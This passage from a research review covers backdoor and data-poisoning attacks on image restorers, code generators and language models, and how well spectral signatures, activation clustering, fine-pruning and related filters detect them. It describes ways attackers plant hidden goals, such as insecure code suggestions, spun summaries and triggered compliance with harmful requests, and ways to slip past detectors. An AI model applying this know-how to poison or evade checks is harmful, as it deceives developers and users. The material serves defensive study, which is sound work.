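As a remedy, Ding and colleagues propose training on small random crops instead of whole images. They reason that a model that removes rain has to learn how to restore an image, not what the whole scene means, so it can learn from crops and still process full images.

Cropping should make an attack harder in two ways. An attacker can hide altered objects near the edges of a picture, where an inspector is less likely to look. If the defender takes most crops from near the centre, few will include those objects, and the attacker has to poison more images or put the objects in more visible places. Cropping also limits where a trigger can go, because the model can connect a trigger with a traffic light only if both appear in the same crop. With crops 48 pixels wide, a cartoon pattern 60 pixels to the side of the light would never share a crop with it. The attacker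 has to put the two close together, which makes them easier for an inspector to notice. Cropping should do much less against the simplest attack, where the red light itself is the trigger, because the model can learn the whole hidden goal from any crop that contains the light.

Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy is incomplete. In preliminary tests they could still add hidden goals to some models trained this way, without using much more poison, but they give no figures. They suggest that flipping images and swapping colour channels might also help.

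Some of these measures may already have been in place when the attacks succeeded. Zhang and colleagues' standard recipe for RCAN trains on 48×48-pixel patches and randomly flips and rotates the images. Ding and colleagues do not say whether they kept this recipe. If they did, their RCAN attacks, including the triggered one, already overcame much of the proposed defence. For the triggered attack on DeRaindrop, Ding and colleagues used smaller training images so that the pattern and the light would be sampled together more often, which suggests that this training also used crops.

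### Later tests on image models

Later work supports the general finding that classifier defences transfer poorly to image-to-image models, but it does not repeat the same tests. Jiang and colleagues described their 2024 attack as the first backdoor against such networks, although Ding and colleagues had published one five years earlier. Jiang and colleagues did not test spectral signatures, which they considered not directly applicable. They fine-tuned five backdoored noise removers on a set of clean images one-tenth the size of the original training data. After 50 epochs, the output for triggered inputs still matched the attacker's picture with an SSIM of at least 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match. This is limited evidence against fine-pruning, because they did not prune first and fine-tuning alone often fails on classifiers too.

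Jiang and colleagues also adapted STRIP, a run-time filter for classifiers. STRIP blends a suspect input with many clean images, on the assumption that a trigger will survive and keep forcing the same output. In the image version, the defender checks whether the output pictures stay alike. Jiang and colleagues blended each test image with 400 clean ones and found that triggered and clean inputs gave very similar results. Their trigger was a faint pattern spread over the whole picture, and blending destroyed it. STRIP therefore failed at least as much because the trigger was fragile as because the outputs were pictures instead of labels.

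In *BadSR*, Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025) still describe research on defences for super-resolution models as limited. They backdoored RCAN and four other models and tested two simple ways of degrading a trigger in the training images. Reducing the number of colour levels left the attack success rate at 70% or more on every model. JPEG compression weakened the attack as image quality fell, with a sharp drop on one model, but heavy compression defeats the purpose of super-resolution. They did not test activation clustering, spectral signatures or pruning.

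## Do they find poisoned examples in the training data of code generators?

The fullest direct tests of activation clustering and spectral signatures on generators come from research on code models. These models name or summarise code, complete unfinished lines, or write programs from descriptions. Developers train them largely on public repositories, which anyone can contribute to, so a reliable filter would be valuable. The two methods found almost all the poisoned examples in some tests and did no better than chance in others.

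### Spectral signatures without labels

The best results are also among the earliest. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, 2020) adapted spectral signatures to models that read a method (a named block of code) and predict its name. The triggers were dead code, which has no effect on what a program does. A fixed trigger was the same line every time, while a grammatical trigger was generated at random from a small set of rules. Compilers can't reliably remove such code. For example, one industrial compiler failed to detect that code was dead when it would run only if the sine of a number was below −2, which is impossible.

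Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi planted one of two backdoors in the model. The first replaced the whole answer with the name "create entry". The second added the word "new" before the correct name.

The outputs are sequences of words, so there were no labels to sort by, and they scored the whole training set together. They tried two kinds of vector to represent each method. The encoder output is a single vector that summarises the input. The decoder computes a context vector for each word it writes, giving more weight to the parts of the input that matter most for that word. A method therefore has several context vectors, and they used the highest score among them. Simpler representations, such as counts of the words in the code, did not separate the poison at all.

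Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi found that the original method's single direction of greatest variation was often too little for code, and argued that a trigger that changes a program's structure can show up in many directions at once. They used the top *k* directions instead. If the rows of *V* are those directions, the score is

*s*(*x*) = ‖(*R*(*x*) − *R̂*)*V*ᵀ‖,

which is the length of the part of the centred vector that lies along them. With *k* = 1, this ranks examples as the original method does. Recall did not rise steadily with *k*, and they settled on *k* = 10.

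They tested seq2seq, a recurrent network that reads code as a string of words, and code2seq, which reads paths through the code's syntax tree. The table gives recall for each kind of vector. Each row covers the two to four attacks they ran at that poison rate.

| Model and language | Poison rate | Recall, encoder output | Recall, context vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| seq2seq, Java | 1% | 3.9–99.6% | 0% |
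| seq2seq, Java | 5% | 48.2–100% | 6.7–100% |
| seq2seq, Java | 10% | 97.2–99.0% | 93.7–98.6% |
| seq2seq, Python | 1% | 99.8–100% | 35.7–56.6% |
| seq2seq, Python | 5% | 99.8–100% | 92.4–100% |
| seq2seq, Python | 10% | 99.9% | 93.2–99.9% |
| code2seq, Java | 1% | 0% | 34.2–64.5% |
| code2seq, Java | 5% | 4.1–17.6% | 93.0–96.9% |
| code2seq, Java | 10% | 27.1–31.9% | 97.6–97.7% |

With the better vector for each attack, recall was at least 93% in 21 of the 24 settings. The three exceptions all had a poison rate of 1%, and in those cases the backdoor still worked on 89% to 98% of triggered inputs after the defender filtered the data and retrained the model. Recall was also high for the backdoor whose hidden goal was only to add a word. On Python that backdoor was weak, working on less than a fifth of triggered inputs, yet the defence found at least 99.8% of its poison using the encoder output.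 Tran and colleagues had found the opposite in images, where weak backdoors were the hardest to detect. The encoder output summarises the input, which contained the trigger, and this may be why a small change to the output had so little effect on recall.

A defender could not count on matching these figures. The encoder output usually worked better for seq2seq, while the context vectors always worked better for code2seq, and using the wrong one could miss nearly all the poisoned examples. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi could tell which was better because they knew which examples they had poisoned. They also knew the poison rate, and removed 1.5 times as many examples as they had added. Removing that many limits precision to two-thirds even if every poisoned example is caught, although at a poison rate of 1% the clean examples lost are then only 0.5% of the training set.

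### Both filters on code completers

A trigger made of inserted code is fairly conspicuous to a defender. *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks that did not need one. They poisoned two code completers, one based on GPT-2, a language model with over 100 million parameters, and one on Pythia, a recurrent network that Microsoft had used in its Visual Studio editor. The attacks aimed to make the completers suggest an insecure setting, either a weak encryption mode or an obsolete version of SSL, a protocol for secure connections. The trigger was any place in a program where the programmer has to choose an encryption mode or protocol version, so the attacker never had to touch the victim's code. In a targeted version, the attacker wanted the bad suggestion to appear only in files from one chosen repository.

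Poisoning the training data barely changed GPT-2's accuracy on its main task, code completion. The model had the right completion among its top five suggestions 92.7% of the time before the attack and 92.6% to 92.9% after it.

Schuster and colleagues then tried both filters on the model's last hidden state. Each filter needed some known poison to set it up, so they gave the defender files from *the attacker's own poisoning set*. They call this defender "extremely strong", and a real one would have no such files. The results were still poor:

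| Model | Attack | Clustering: recall | Clustering: false positives | Spectral: recall | Spectral: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | encryption | 86.0% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 83.2% |
| GPT-2 | SSL | 75.0% | 45.0% | 43.0% | 48.8% |
| GPT-2 | encryption, targeted | 92.3% | 41.2% | 82.7% | 89.8% |
| GPT-2 | SSL, targeted | 73.0% | 42.9% | 57.0% | 57.2% |
| Pythia | encryption | 100% | 87.5% | 39.0% | 54.8% |
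| Pythia | SSL | 100% | 33.6% | 98.0% | 20.5% |
| Pythia | encryption, targeted | 100% | 54.9% | 42.3% | 50.1% |
| Pythia | SSL, targeted | 99.7% | 44.5% | 100% | 17.8% |

The recall figures are fairly high, but they need to be compared with the false positive rates beside them. A filter that flagged 80% of files at random would catch about 80% of the poisoned files and wrongly flag about 80% of the clean ones, so a filter does better than chance only if its recall exceeds its false positive rate. Spectral signatures did no better than chance in six of the eight tests, including all four on GPT-2, because they were at least as likely to flag a clean file as a poisoned one. Clustering did better than chance in every test, but by only five percentage points in the first row.

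Spectral signatures clearly succeeded only against the two SSL attacks on Pythia. Those attacks worked much better than the encryption attacks on the same model, which fits Tran and colleagues' account that training amplifies the signal of an effective trigger. The GPT-2 results don't fit that account. The untargeted encryption attack made the insecure mode that model's top suggestion every time, but spectral signatures still did slightly worse than chance.

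### The cost of false positives

These figures are worse in practice when few files are poisoned. Suppose a developer has 10,000 files, 100 of them poisoned, and clustering performs as it did in the first row of the table. It flags 86 of the poisoned files and 8,019 (81%) of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 86 of the 8,105 flagged files are poisoned, so precision is about 1%, about the same as picking files at random.

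Discarding every flagged file would be no better. The developer would lose four-fifths of the data, and the poison rate would fall only from 1% to 0.74%, since 14 of the remaining 1,895 files would be poisoned.

The best result in the table, 100% recall with 17.8% false positives, would flag all 100 poisoned files and 1,762 clean ones. Precision would be only about 5%, but the remaining 8,138 files would all be clean. However, the developer could not know which row of the table applied. On the same model, spectral signatures missed more than half of the poisoned files in the encryption attacks while flagging at least half of the clean files.

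### A false success

A later experiment seemed much more encouraging. In *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024) attacked CodeGen, a family of language models for code, and ran spectral signatures on the 350-million-parameter version. Their poisoned files disguised part of the insecure code so that it never appeared in full, and the model learned to supply the missing word when a particular comment, such as a licence notice, was nearby.

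For nine of the ten attacks they tested, discarding the 2% of training files with the highest scores removed between 56% and 66% of the poison. Precision was 70% to 82%, compared with about 2.5% for files chosen at random. Discarding about 3% was enough to reach a recall of 80%. The tenth attack, which used numbers in a comment to specify which words the model should copy, was much harder to find, with a recall of 31%. Using up to ten directions instead of one changed the results very little, unlike in Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's experiments.

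When Rubel and colleagues looked at individual files, however, the scores had little to do with the backdoor. They had made their thousands of poisoned files by copying 40 originals with small changes. Unaltered copies of an original scored about as high as poisoned ones, and some clean files that happened to contain the trigger scored very low. They suspected that the filter was detecting near-duplicates, so they repeated the test with poisoned files that were nearly all different. Discarding the highest-scoring 2% of the data now removed only about 1.6% of the poison, slightly less than random deletion would. To remove 80% of the poison, the defender had to discard 86% of the data.

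The change did not weaken the attacks much. Four of the six attacks that Rubel and colleagues rebuilt in this way still produced insecure code in 46% to 64% of completions when the trigger was present. An ordinary deduplication tool, which needs no trained model, could also easily have caught the original poison.

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi made their poisoned examples from thousands of different methods, so duplicates cannot account for their success. The two studies also used different representations. Rubel and colleagues tested only the last hidden layer, averaged over the whole file. They accept that another layer might work better, but add that a defender who does not know the attack cannot simply pick the best one.

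### Poison without a trigger

*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) studies poisoning attacks that use no trigger. The models it tests, CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and AST-T5, turn English descriptions into Python. A clean training example pairs a description with secure code, and the attacker poisons it by swapping in insecure code that does the same job, leaving the description unchanged. The attacker wants the model to write vulnerable code for certain kinds of ordinary-looking request.

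Improta trained each model on 1,200 examples, with poison rates from 0% to 20%, and reported the F1 score of each defence. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *r* as 2*Pr*/(*P* + *r*), so it is high only when both are. The best scores all came at a poison rate of 20%:

| Defence | Best F1 | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 0.34 | CodeT5+; precision 50%, recall 25% |
| Activation clustering | 0.40 | AST-T5 |
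| Static analysis | 0.70 | no model needed; precision 80%, recall 62% |

If 20% of the examples are poisoned, a trivial filter that flags every example has 20% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 0.33. The best F1 for spectral signatures is barely higher than this, and the best for clustering is only a little higher still.

Spectral signatures did better than random flagging on CodeT5+. When 20% of the training data was poisoned, half of the examples the method flagged were poisoned, but it missed three-quarters of the poisoned examples. On CodeBERT, the weakest generator of the three, its precision at the same poisoning rate was 3%, far below the 20% that random flagging would achieve.

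Clustering was also unstable on unpoisoned data. Improta tried several ways of compressing and grouping the activations. The share of clean examples wrongly flagged ranged from 1% to 61%, depending on the combination of methods and the model.

Real attacks would be harder to find than these. Improta calls a 20% poisoning rate unrealistically high and cites attacks that succeed with less than 3%. At 5%, the lowest nonzero rate in the study, the best F1 for spectral signatures was 0.19, with 28% recall and 14% precision. Improta did not run a matching attack with a trigger, so the study cannot separate the effect of the missing trigger from that of the generative task. The dataset is also tiny for code generation.

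### Reading the code instead of the activations

Static analysis, which examines code without running it, did better because it looks for security flaws in the code itself. Improta used Semgrep, which matches code against a library of patterns for known flaws. Semgrep reads the output half of each training pair, which in this attack is the insecure code the attacker wants the model to generate. Detection therefore doesn't depend on whether the description contains a trigger, or on whether the model represents poisoned and clean examples differently.

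Semgrep's recall was therefore steady, between 58% and 62% at every poison rate. Its precision rose from 30% at a poison rate of 5% to 80% at 20%, largely because more of the examples were poisoned. At 5%, Semgrep caught 35 of the 60 poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 80 of the 1,140 clean ones, a false positive rate of 7%. If the same rates held for 10,000 files with 100 poisoned, it would flag 58 poisoned files and about 695 clean ones. Precision would be just under 8%, which is higher than for either filter on the code completers, but there would still be about a dozen false alarms for each poisoned file caught.

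The analyser also works only for hidden goals that involve insecure code. It isn't designed to flag a method wrongly named "create entry", for example. It detects insecure code regardless of who wrote it or why, so some of its finds are honest mistakes and others are harmless code that matches a broad rule.

An attacker can also hide the flaw. Rubel and colleagues ran Semgrep on attacks built around seven security flaws, with 2,800 poisoned files for each, and wrote extra rules for five of the flaws to help it detect them. When the insecure code appeared openly, the rules flagged more than 2,300 files for six of the seven flaws and 1,120 for the other. When the code was disguised, they flagged no files for five of the flaws. For each of the other two, they flagged 80 files, all copies of a single original that contained unrelated code matching a rule. The rules could not match the flaw in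 its disguised form, but the trained model could still write it.

### How much poison can be left behind

All these studies measure detection, but a developer needs to know whether the backdoor survives. In Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's work, high recall did not always remove the backdoor. In one code2seq experiment at a 5% poison rate, the filter removed 96% of the poison, but the backdoor still worked on 32% of triggered inputs after retraining. The attack had added about 25,800 poisoned methods, so roughly 1,000 remained after filtering.

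*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* examines this gap using models that summarise Python code, poisoned so that each triggered input produces one fixed, reassuring sentence. The researchers compared fixed and grammatical triggers with adaptive ones, which change to suit the surrounding code. They tried 28 configurations of spectral signatures on each of nine attacks and retrained the model after filtering. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time.

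The next table shows the attack success rate after filtering. The first figure in each cell is for the configuration that earlier studies used (*k* = 10), and the second is for the best one found.

| Trigger | 1% poison | 5% poison | 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0% / 0% | 98% / 28% | 100% / 42% |
| Grammatical | 0% / 0% | 100% / 4% | 100% / 99% |
| Adaptive | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 39% / 14% |

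The usual configuration stopped every attack at the lowest poison rate but failed against most attacks at higher rates. Better settings helped greatly in some cases, but finding them involved retraining the model each time and testing it with the real trigger. No single configuration was best in every case. At 1% poison, using ten or more directions left an average attack success rate of 11%, compared with 98% for three or fewer. At 5% and 10%, fewer directions were slightly better on average. A defender would therefore need to know roughly how much of the data was poisoned to choose the number of directions.

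Recall was a poor guide to whether the defence had worked. Across all configurations, its rank correlation with the defence's success (one minus the attack success rate) was only 0.31, where 1 means the rankings agree perfectly, and at poison rates of 5% and 10% it was close to zero. The share of the *remaining* data that was clean predicted success much better, with an overall correlation of 0.76. Removing 90% of the poison leaves a poison rate of 0.1% if the attacker began with 1%, but more than 1% if the attacker began with 10%, which may be enough for the attack to succeed. A real defender can't compute either measure, because both require knowing which examples are poisoned, but they are useful for comparing defences in the laboratory.

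A smaller test on Qwen2.5-Coder, a more recent language model for code with 1.5 billion parameters, shows how little poison a backdoor may need. The poison rate was 1%. With a fixed trigger, the filter removed about nine-tenths of the poison, leaving less than 0.1% of the remaining examples poisoned, but the attack still succeeded every time. Increasing *k* from 10 to 50 halved the success rate for grammatical triggers, from 100% to 50%, and for adaptive ones, from 25% to 12.5%. Every rate is a multiple of one-eighth, which suggests that the researchers had very few test inputs, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The fixed trigger's survival fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data.

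### Repairing the model instead

Fine-pruning does not require finding the poisoned files, and it removed these backdoors more reliably than the filters detected the poisoned files. Schuster and colleagues pruned 80% of the units in GPT-2's last layer, then fine-tuned the model. After data poisoning, the insecure encryption mode was the top suggestion 100% of the time, and fine-pruning reduced this to 0%. The rate for the obsolete SSL version fell from 90.5% to 0.1%. Fine-pruning was less effective on Pythia, where the rate for the targeted SSL attack fell from 96.7% to 33.3%.

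Schuster and colleagues report that the defence reduced accuracy on the primary task by up to 2.3 percentage points for GPT-2 and 6.9 for Pythia, though some rows of their table imply slightly larger losses. They consider this significant for a code completer, where developers compete over small gains. The attack itself had reduced accuracy by far less. A developer with no evidence of a backdoor would have to accept a noticeably worse model to guard against one that might not exist.

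Rubel and colleagues later found that this drawback is avoidable. They pruned only 4% or 8% of the neurons in the 350-million-parameter CodeGen and fine-tuned it on 3 GB of clean code. For five of the six attacks they tested, the trigger then made almost no difference to how often the model wrote insecure code. The sixth attack made the model choose too few rounds of password hashing, and 11% to 15% of triggered completions remained insecure, down from 68%. The model's scores on ordinary code were as good as before or slightly better.

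The difference is probably due to the clean data. The original poisoned training set was also about 3 GB, so the defender needed as much trusted code as the developer had used. Someone with that much could have trained on it alone. Rubel and colleagues did not test fine-tuning without pruning, but pruning 8% of the neurons worked little better than pruning 4%, which suggests that most of the effect came from fine-tuning.

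## Why does the signal vanish when the hidden goal leaves the primary task intact?

Spectral signatures found nearly all the poisoned examples for some code models but did no better than chance for others. The method can therefore work on a generator, but its success depends on how much variation the poisoned examples add to the activations relative to the variation already there. A short calculation shows why the added variation is often too small to detect.

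### How much variance poison adds

Suppose the average clean activation vector and the average poisoned one differ by Δ, and a share ε of the examples is poisoned. The average of the whole dataset lies on the line between the two, at a distance of ε‖Δ‖ from the clean average and (1 − ε)‖Δ‖ from the poisoned one. Variance is the average squared distance from the overall average, so the gap between the groups contributes

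(1 − ε) · ε²‖Δ‖² + ε · (1 − ε)²‖Δ‖² = ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖²

along that line. The spread within each group comes on top. In the proof by Tran and colleagues, the full covariance matrix, which gives the variance in every direction, is

Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ,

where Σ_D and Σ_W are the covariances of the clean and poisoned groups. Spectral signatures scores examples along the direction in which Σ is largest. The poison therefore has to add enough variance to pull that direction towards itself.

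In one case where the method worked, Tran and colleagues added 500 poisoned cars to 5,000 images labelled "cat", which moved the average vector by 7.34. This distance is ε‖Δ‖ with ε = 1/11, so the two groups were about 81 apart and the gap contributed a variance of about 539. The largest variance in any direction among the clean cats was about 207, so the poison dominated. The groups were only about 5.6 standard deviations apart, while the theorem requires 8.1 at this poison rate, so the filter can work even when the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

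The same expression applies to activation clustering. The objective of k-means with two clusters is to minimise the variance within them, which is equivalent to maximising *p*(1 − *p*)*d*², where *p* is one cluster's share of the data and *d* is the distance between the centres. An even split gives 0.25*d*². For a split that isolates a 1% group of poisoned examples to give a higher value, the group's centre would have to be about five times as far from the centre of the rest as the even split's centres are from each other.

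### Pooling the classes

All of this assumes the defender can examine one label at a time. Without labels, the same 500 poisoned images are part of a dataset of 50,500, so the poison rate falls from 9.1% to 1%, and ε(1 − ε) falls about eightfold, from 0.083 to 0.0098. If the gap stayed at 81, the poison would contribute a variance of about 64, far less than the 207 among the cats alone.

Pooling also increases the clean variation, because it now includes differences between classes. Six of CIFAR-10's ten classes are animals and four are vehicles, so the gap between animals and vehicles contributes 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 times the squared distance between their averages. To contribute as much at a rate of 1%, the poison would have to be about five times as far from the clean average as animals are from vehicles. It may instead be closer than before, because a car that is conspicuous among cats is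 less unusual in pooled data that also contains 5,000 ordinary cars.

This could explain why each of Ding and colleagues' clusters contained about half the poisoned samples. With no labels to sort by, k-means could have split the street scenes by brightness or amount of sky, neither of which is related to the backdoor. They did not examine what the images in each cluster had in common.

### Clean variation in other directions

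The signal can also disappear when labels are available. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) tested spectral signatures on CIFAR-10 with a one-pixel trigger, varying the number of poisoned images added to a class of 5,000. The filter removed the backdoor completely with 512 or more poisoned images. It failed with 64 to 256, although 125 were enough for the attack to succeed on 63% of triggered images. In this range the filter made matters worse by discarding clean images and leaving the poison in place. Tran and colleagues had usually succeeded with 250 poisoned images, so the threshold depends on the network and the trigger.

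Hayase and colleagues found that the direction separating poisoned from clean images often had little variance, while the clean images varied much more in other directions. Suppose that clean activations have a variance of 100 horizontally and 1 vertically, and that 10% of examples are poisoned and sit together 15 units directly above the centre. Although the poisoned examples are 15 vertical standard deviations from the clean average, they raise the vertical variance only to about 21, while the horizontal variance is still 90. The filter therefore scores examples by their horizontal distance from the average. That distance is zero for every poisoned example, so they all get the lowest possible score.

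*Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) gives a general construction of this kind. As the clean variance grows, the top direction can become almost perpendicular to the poison's direction, and filtering then does not reduce the poisoned share of the data.

Hayase and colleagues whiten the data, rescaling it so that clean examples vary equally in every direction. In the example above, the poison would then account for nearly all the excess variance and be easy to find. The defender doesn't know which examples are clean, so SPECTRE estimates their average and covariance with methods that tolerate some contamination. Using the covariance of the whole dataset would also rescale the poison's direction and hide the poison again. In the one-pixel test, SPECTRE removed the backdoor at every poison level.

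SPECTRE is still a defence for classifiers, since it first identifies the label under attack and then examines that label's examples. It also needs a lot of data, because in theory its estimate requires a number of examples that grows with *d*²/ε², where *d* is the number of dimensions. Hayase and colleagues had 4,096 dimensions and 5,000 examples per label, so they first had to compress the vectors, and a poor choice of how many dimensions to keep could make the defence fail.

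### Averaging over a long input

A classifier's last hidden layer produces one vector per image, but a language model's produces one per token. To compare whole files or articles, a defender often averages the token vectors, which can dilute the signal from a backdoor that affects only a few tokens.

If a trigger shifts the vectors of 5 tokens by 6 units each in a 100-token text, the average shifts by only 5 × 6/100 = 0.3 units. The variance that the poison adds is proportional to the square of the shift, so a shift 20 times smaller reduces it 400-fold.

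Averaging also reduces random noise. If each token has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in the average of 100 tokens is only 0.1, and a shift of 0.3 would still be noticeable. Differences in content don't cancel, because an article about football differs from one about interest rates in nearly every sentence. If the averages vary between articles with a standard deviation of 1, that variation hides a shift of 0.3.

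Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's work on method names provides some evidence of this. In code2seq, the encoder output led to far lower recall than the context vectors. They attribute the difference to averaging, since the encoder output is the average of the vectors for all the paths through a program's syntax tree. In seq2seq, the encoder output is the network's final state instead of an average, and it usually worked well.

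Keeping every position separate may not solve the problem either. If an image model's activations change only where the traffic light is, and the light is equally likely to be in any of 100 places, then the average change in each place across all the poisoned images is a hundredth of the change in a single image. Δ is then a tenth as long as it would be if the light never moved, and it contributes a hundredth as much to the variance.

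### Growing datasets

Language models are a harder case still, because an attacker does not need more poison as the training set grows. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens, made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model but only 0.00016% for the largest. The researchers measured the backdoor's effect by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. An increase of 50 indicated a successful attack, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in every model.

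The pattern also held in other settings. Souly and colleagues resumed training of the 6.9-billion-parameter open language model Pythia and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

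A spectral filter's ability to detect poison depends on the poison's share of the dataset. If Δ and the clean variation stay the same, the filter can detect poison in a dataset ten times as large only if there is about ten times as much of it, while the attacker still needs only the original amount. If ε is the poisoned share of tokens, Tran and colleagues' condition requires the poisoned and clean averages to be about 410 standard deviations apart for the smallest model and about 1,900 for the largest. The real threshold may be much lower, as it was for the cats, but it should rise in the same way.

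Souly and colleagues did not test any filter, and their attacks replaced the model's normal behaviour instead of adding to it. They also did not show that 250 documents would be enough for a subtler goal, or that these backdoors would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In the Pythia experiments, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor.

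### Hidden goals that do not conflict with the task

The calculation so far takes the size of Δ as given, but Δ should also be smaller when the hidden goal is compatible with the primary task. According to Tran and colleagues, training amplifies the trigger because only the trigger predicts the changed label. If the ordinary content of the input already accounts for most of the correct output, training should amplify the trigger less.

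Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov formalise this kind of backdoor. In a conventional attack, the attacker chooses an output for each triggered input, and that output is wrong. In what they call a meta-backdoor, the attacker chooses only a test that the output must pass. The test is a predicate,

*t*\*ₘₑₜₐ : 𝒴 → {0, 1},

which takes any possible output and returns 1 if it meets the attacker's goal, such as being favourable to a politician. Let *Y* be the set of acceptable outputs for a particular input. The model can do both jobs if at least one output in *Y* passes the test. When *Y* contains only one output, as in most classification or in marking each word in a sentence as a noun, verb and so on, a backdoor that changes the output must make it wrong.

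In their main experiments, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained the backdoored models themselves, using a second model, such as a sentiment classifier, to check whether the output met the hidden goal. They call this "model spinning". Most tests used BART, an encoder-decoder model with 140 million parameters, and a name or other word as the trigger. The table compares a clean model with a backdoored one on inputs that contain the trigger.

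| Primary task | Hidden goal | Quality score | Outputs that meet the hidden goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising BBC news | positive tone | ROUGE-1 41.7 → 40.2 | 41.2% → 65.3% |
| Summarising BBC news | toxic language | ROUGE-1 41.7 → 40.3 | 31.3% → 48.9% |
| Summarising BBC news | implying "success" | ROUGE-1 41.7 → 38.8 | 14.6% → 43.4% |
| Summarising dialogues | positive tone | ROUGE-1 48.0 → 46.5 | 52.3% → 75.8% |
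| Summarising articles from 38 publishers | positive tone | ROUGE-1 38.6 → 35.0 | 48.9% → 51.3% |
| German–English translation | chosen sentiment | BLEU 39.4 → 32.1 | 31.2% → 53.6% |

One article was about a lion that escaped from a South African park. The backdoored model's summary called the animal a "badass lion" but was otherwise ordinary. It scored slightly higher on ROUGE than the clean model's summary.

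The attack did not always work so well. It barely changed the tone for the 38 publishers, and some news was too bleak for a summary to be both positive and coherent. Translation quality fell much more than summary quality. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov think this was because the texts were so short that changing one word could alter the meaning. A sentence also has fewer acceptable translations than an article has summaries, so it is harder to pursue a hidden goal without damaging the translation.

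ROUGE is also a weak test of whether the primary task is intact, because it does not check facts. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors* (2021), an earlier version of the study, includes two summaries of an article about Michelin buying a business. The backdoored model wrote that the price was undisclosed when the trigger was absent, but gave a price of £1.5 billion when it was present. At least one of these summaries is wrong, so a change of tone can come with factual errors.

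Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that existing defences for image classifiers do not apply to these attacks. Those defences assume that each input has a single correct label that is easy to compute, and that the trigger changes that label. Some also assume trigger dominance, meaning that the trigger determines the whole output regardless of the rest of the input. A reader cannot tell from a positive summary of a news article alone whether the model has a backdoor.

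This is a good argument against checking outputs for errors but a weaker one against filters that examine activations. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov assumed that the defender could only query the model, which rules out activation clustering. They did not measure Δ or run either filter. Most of their experiments also had no poisoned dataset to filter, because the attacker controlled the training.

### Comparing outputs with and without a name

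Their own countermeasure requires only querying the model. The defender lists words that might be triggers, such as the names of companies and politicians, and inserts each into a set of test articles. The model summarises every article with and without the word, and a separate language model turns the summaries into vectors. For each word, the defender then calculates the average distance between the vectors of the two summaries.

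A name that changes the summaries unusually much is suspicious. If *x* is the average distance for one name and *M* is the median over all the names, the defender flags the name when

(*x* − *M*)/(1.4826 · MAD) > 2.24.

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a name's value from *M*. Like the median, it changes little when one value is extreme. If *M* = 0.20 and MAD = 0.02, the cut-off would be about 0.27.

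This method avoids the problem of varied content by comparing each article with itself. Summaries of a football story and an interest-rate story may differ greatly, but the defender measures only how much each summary changes when the name is added. A small, consistent effect can then be detected, even if comparing different articles would hide it.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested the method on three backdoored models with different hidden goals and "Twitter" as the trigger. They tried 40 names from the Fortune 500 list of large US companies, and the method identified the trigger in all three models. "Facebook" also scored high on the backdoored models, probably because its meaning is close to that of "Twitter".

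The method can find only triggers on the list, and each extra name requires running the whole test set again. Longer lists also produce more false alarms. If the distances for harmless names followed a normal distribution, about 1.3% would exceed the cut-off by chance. With 40 independent names, the method would flag at least one name in about 40% of clean models. An attacker could also train the model to keep its triggered outputs close to its normal ones. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that this would weaken the spin, but they did not run the detector on models trained to evade it.

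### Missing triggers and correct labels

A rival explanation for the failures on generators is that the attacks were of a kind that also defeats these filters on classifiers. Many of them had no separate trigger or contained nothing that corresponds to a wrong label. In Ding and colleagues' simplest attack, the trigger was an ordinary red light. In Schuster and colleagues' attack, it was the place where a programmer chooses a security setting. Improta's attacks had no trigger.

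Classifier studies support this explanation. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) reports a clean-label attack on four image datasets in which the poisoned images had no unusual spectral scores. Fine-pruning did not help either, because it lowered accuracy along with the attack success rate. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, spectral signatures missed all 100 poisoned images for most pairs of classes. Choosing the same number of images at random would have found about 15 each time.

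Correct labels may be only part of the reason for that last failure. In its main experiments, *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* retrained only the network's final layer on the poisoned data. The layers below it were frozen, so training could not have amplified the trigger there as it did in Tran and colleagues' networks.

Filters can also fail on classifiers because the attacker has designed the attack to evade them. In *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) confirmed that poisoned and clean examples were separable in a wide range of existing attacks. They then largely removed this separation with attacks that weakened the link between trigger and label during training and used more varied triggers. Low poison rates can have a similar effect. In *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021),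 both filters failed at a poison rate of 0.4%. On one network, the silhouette scores for all ten labels were between 0.31 and 0.34, so they did not distinguish the poisoned class.

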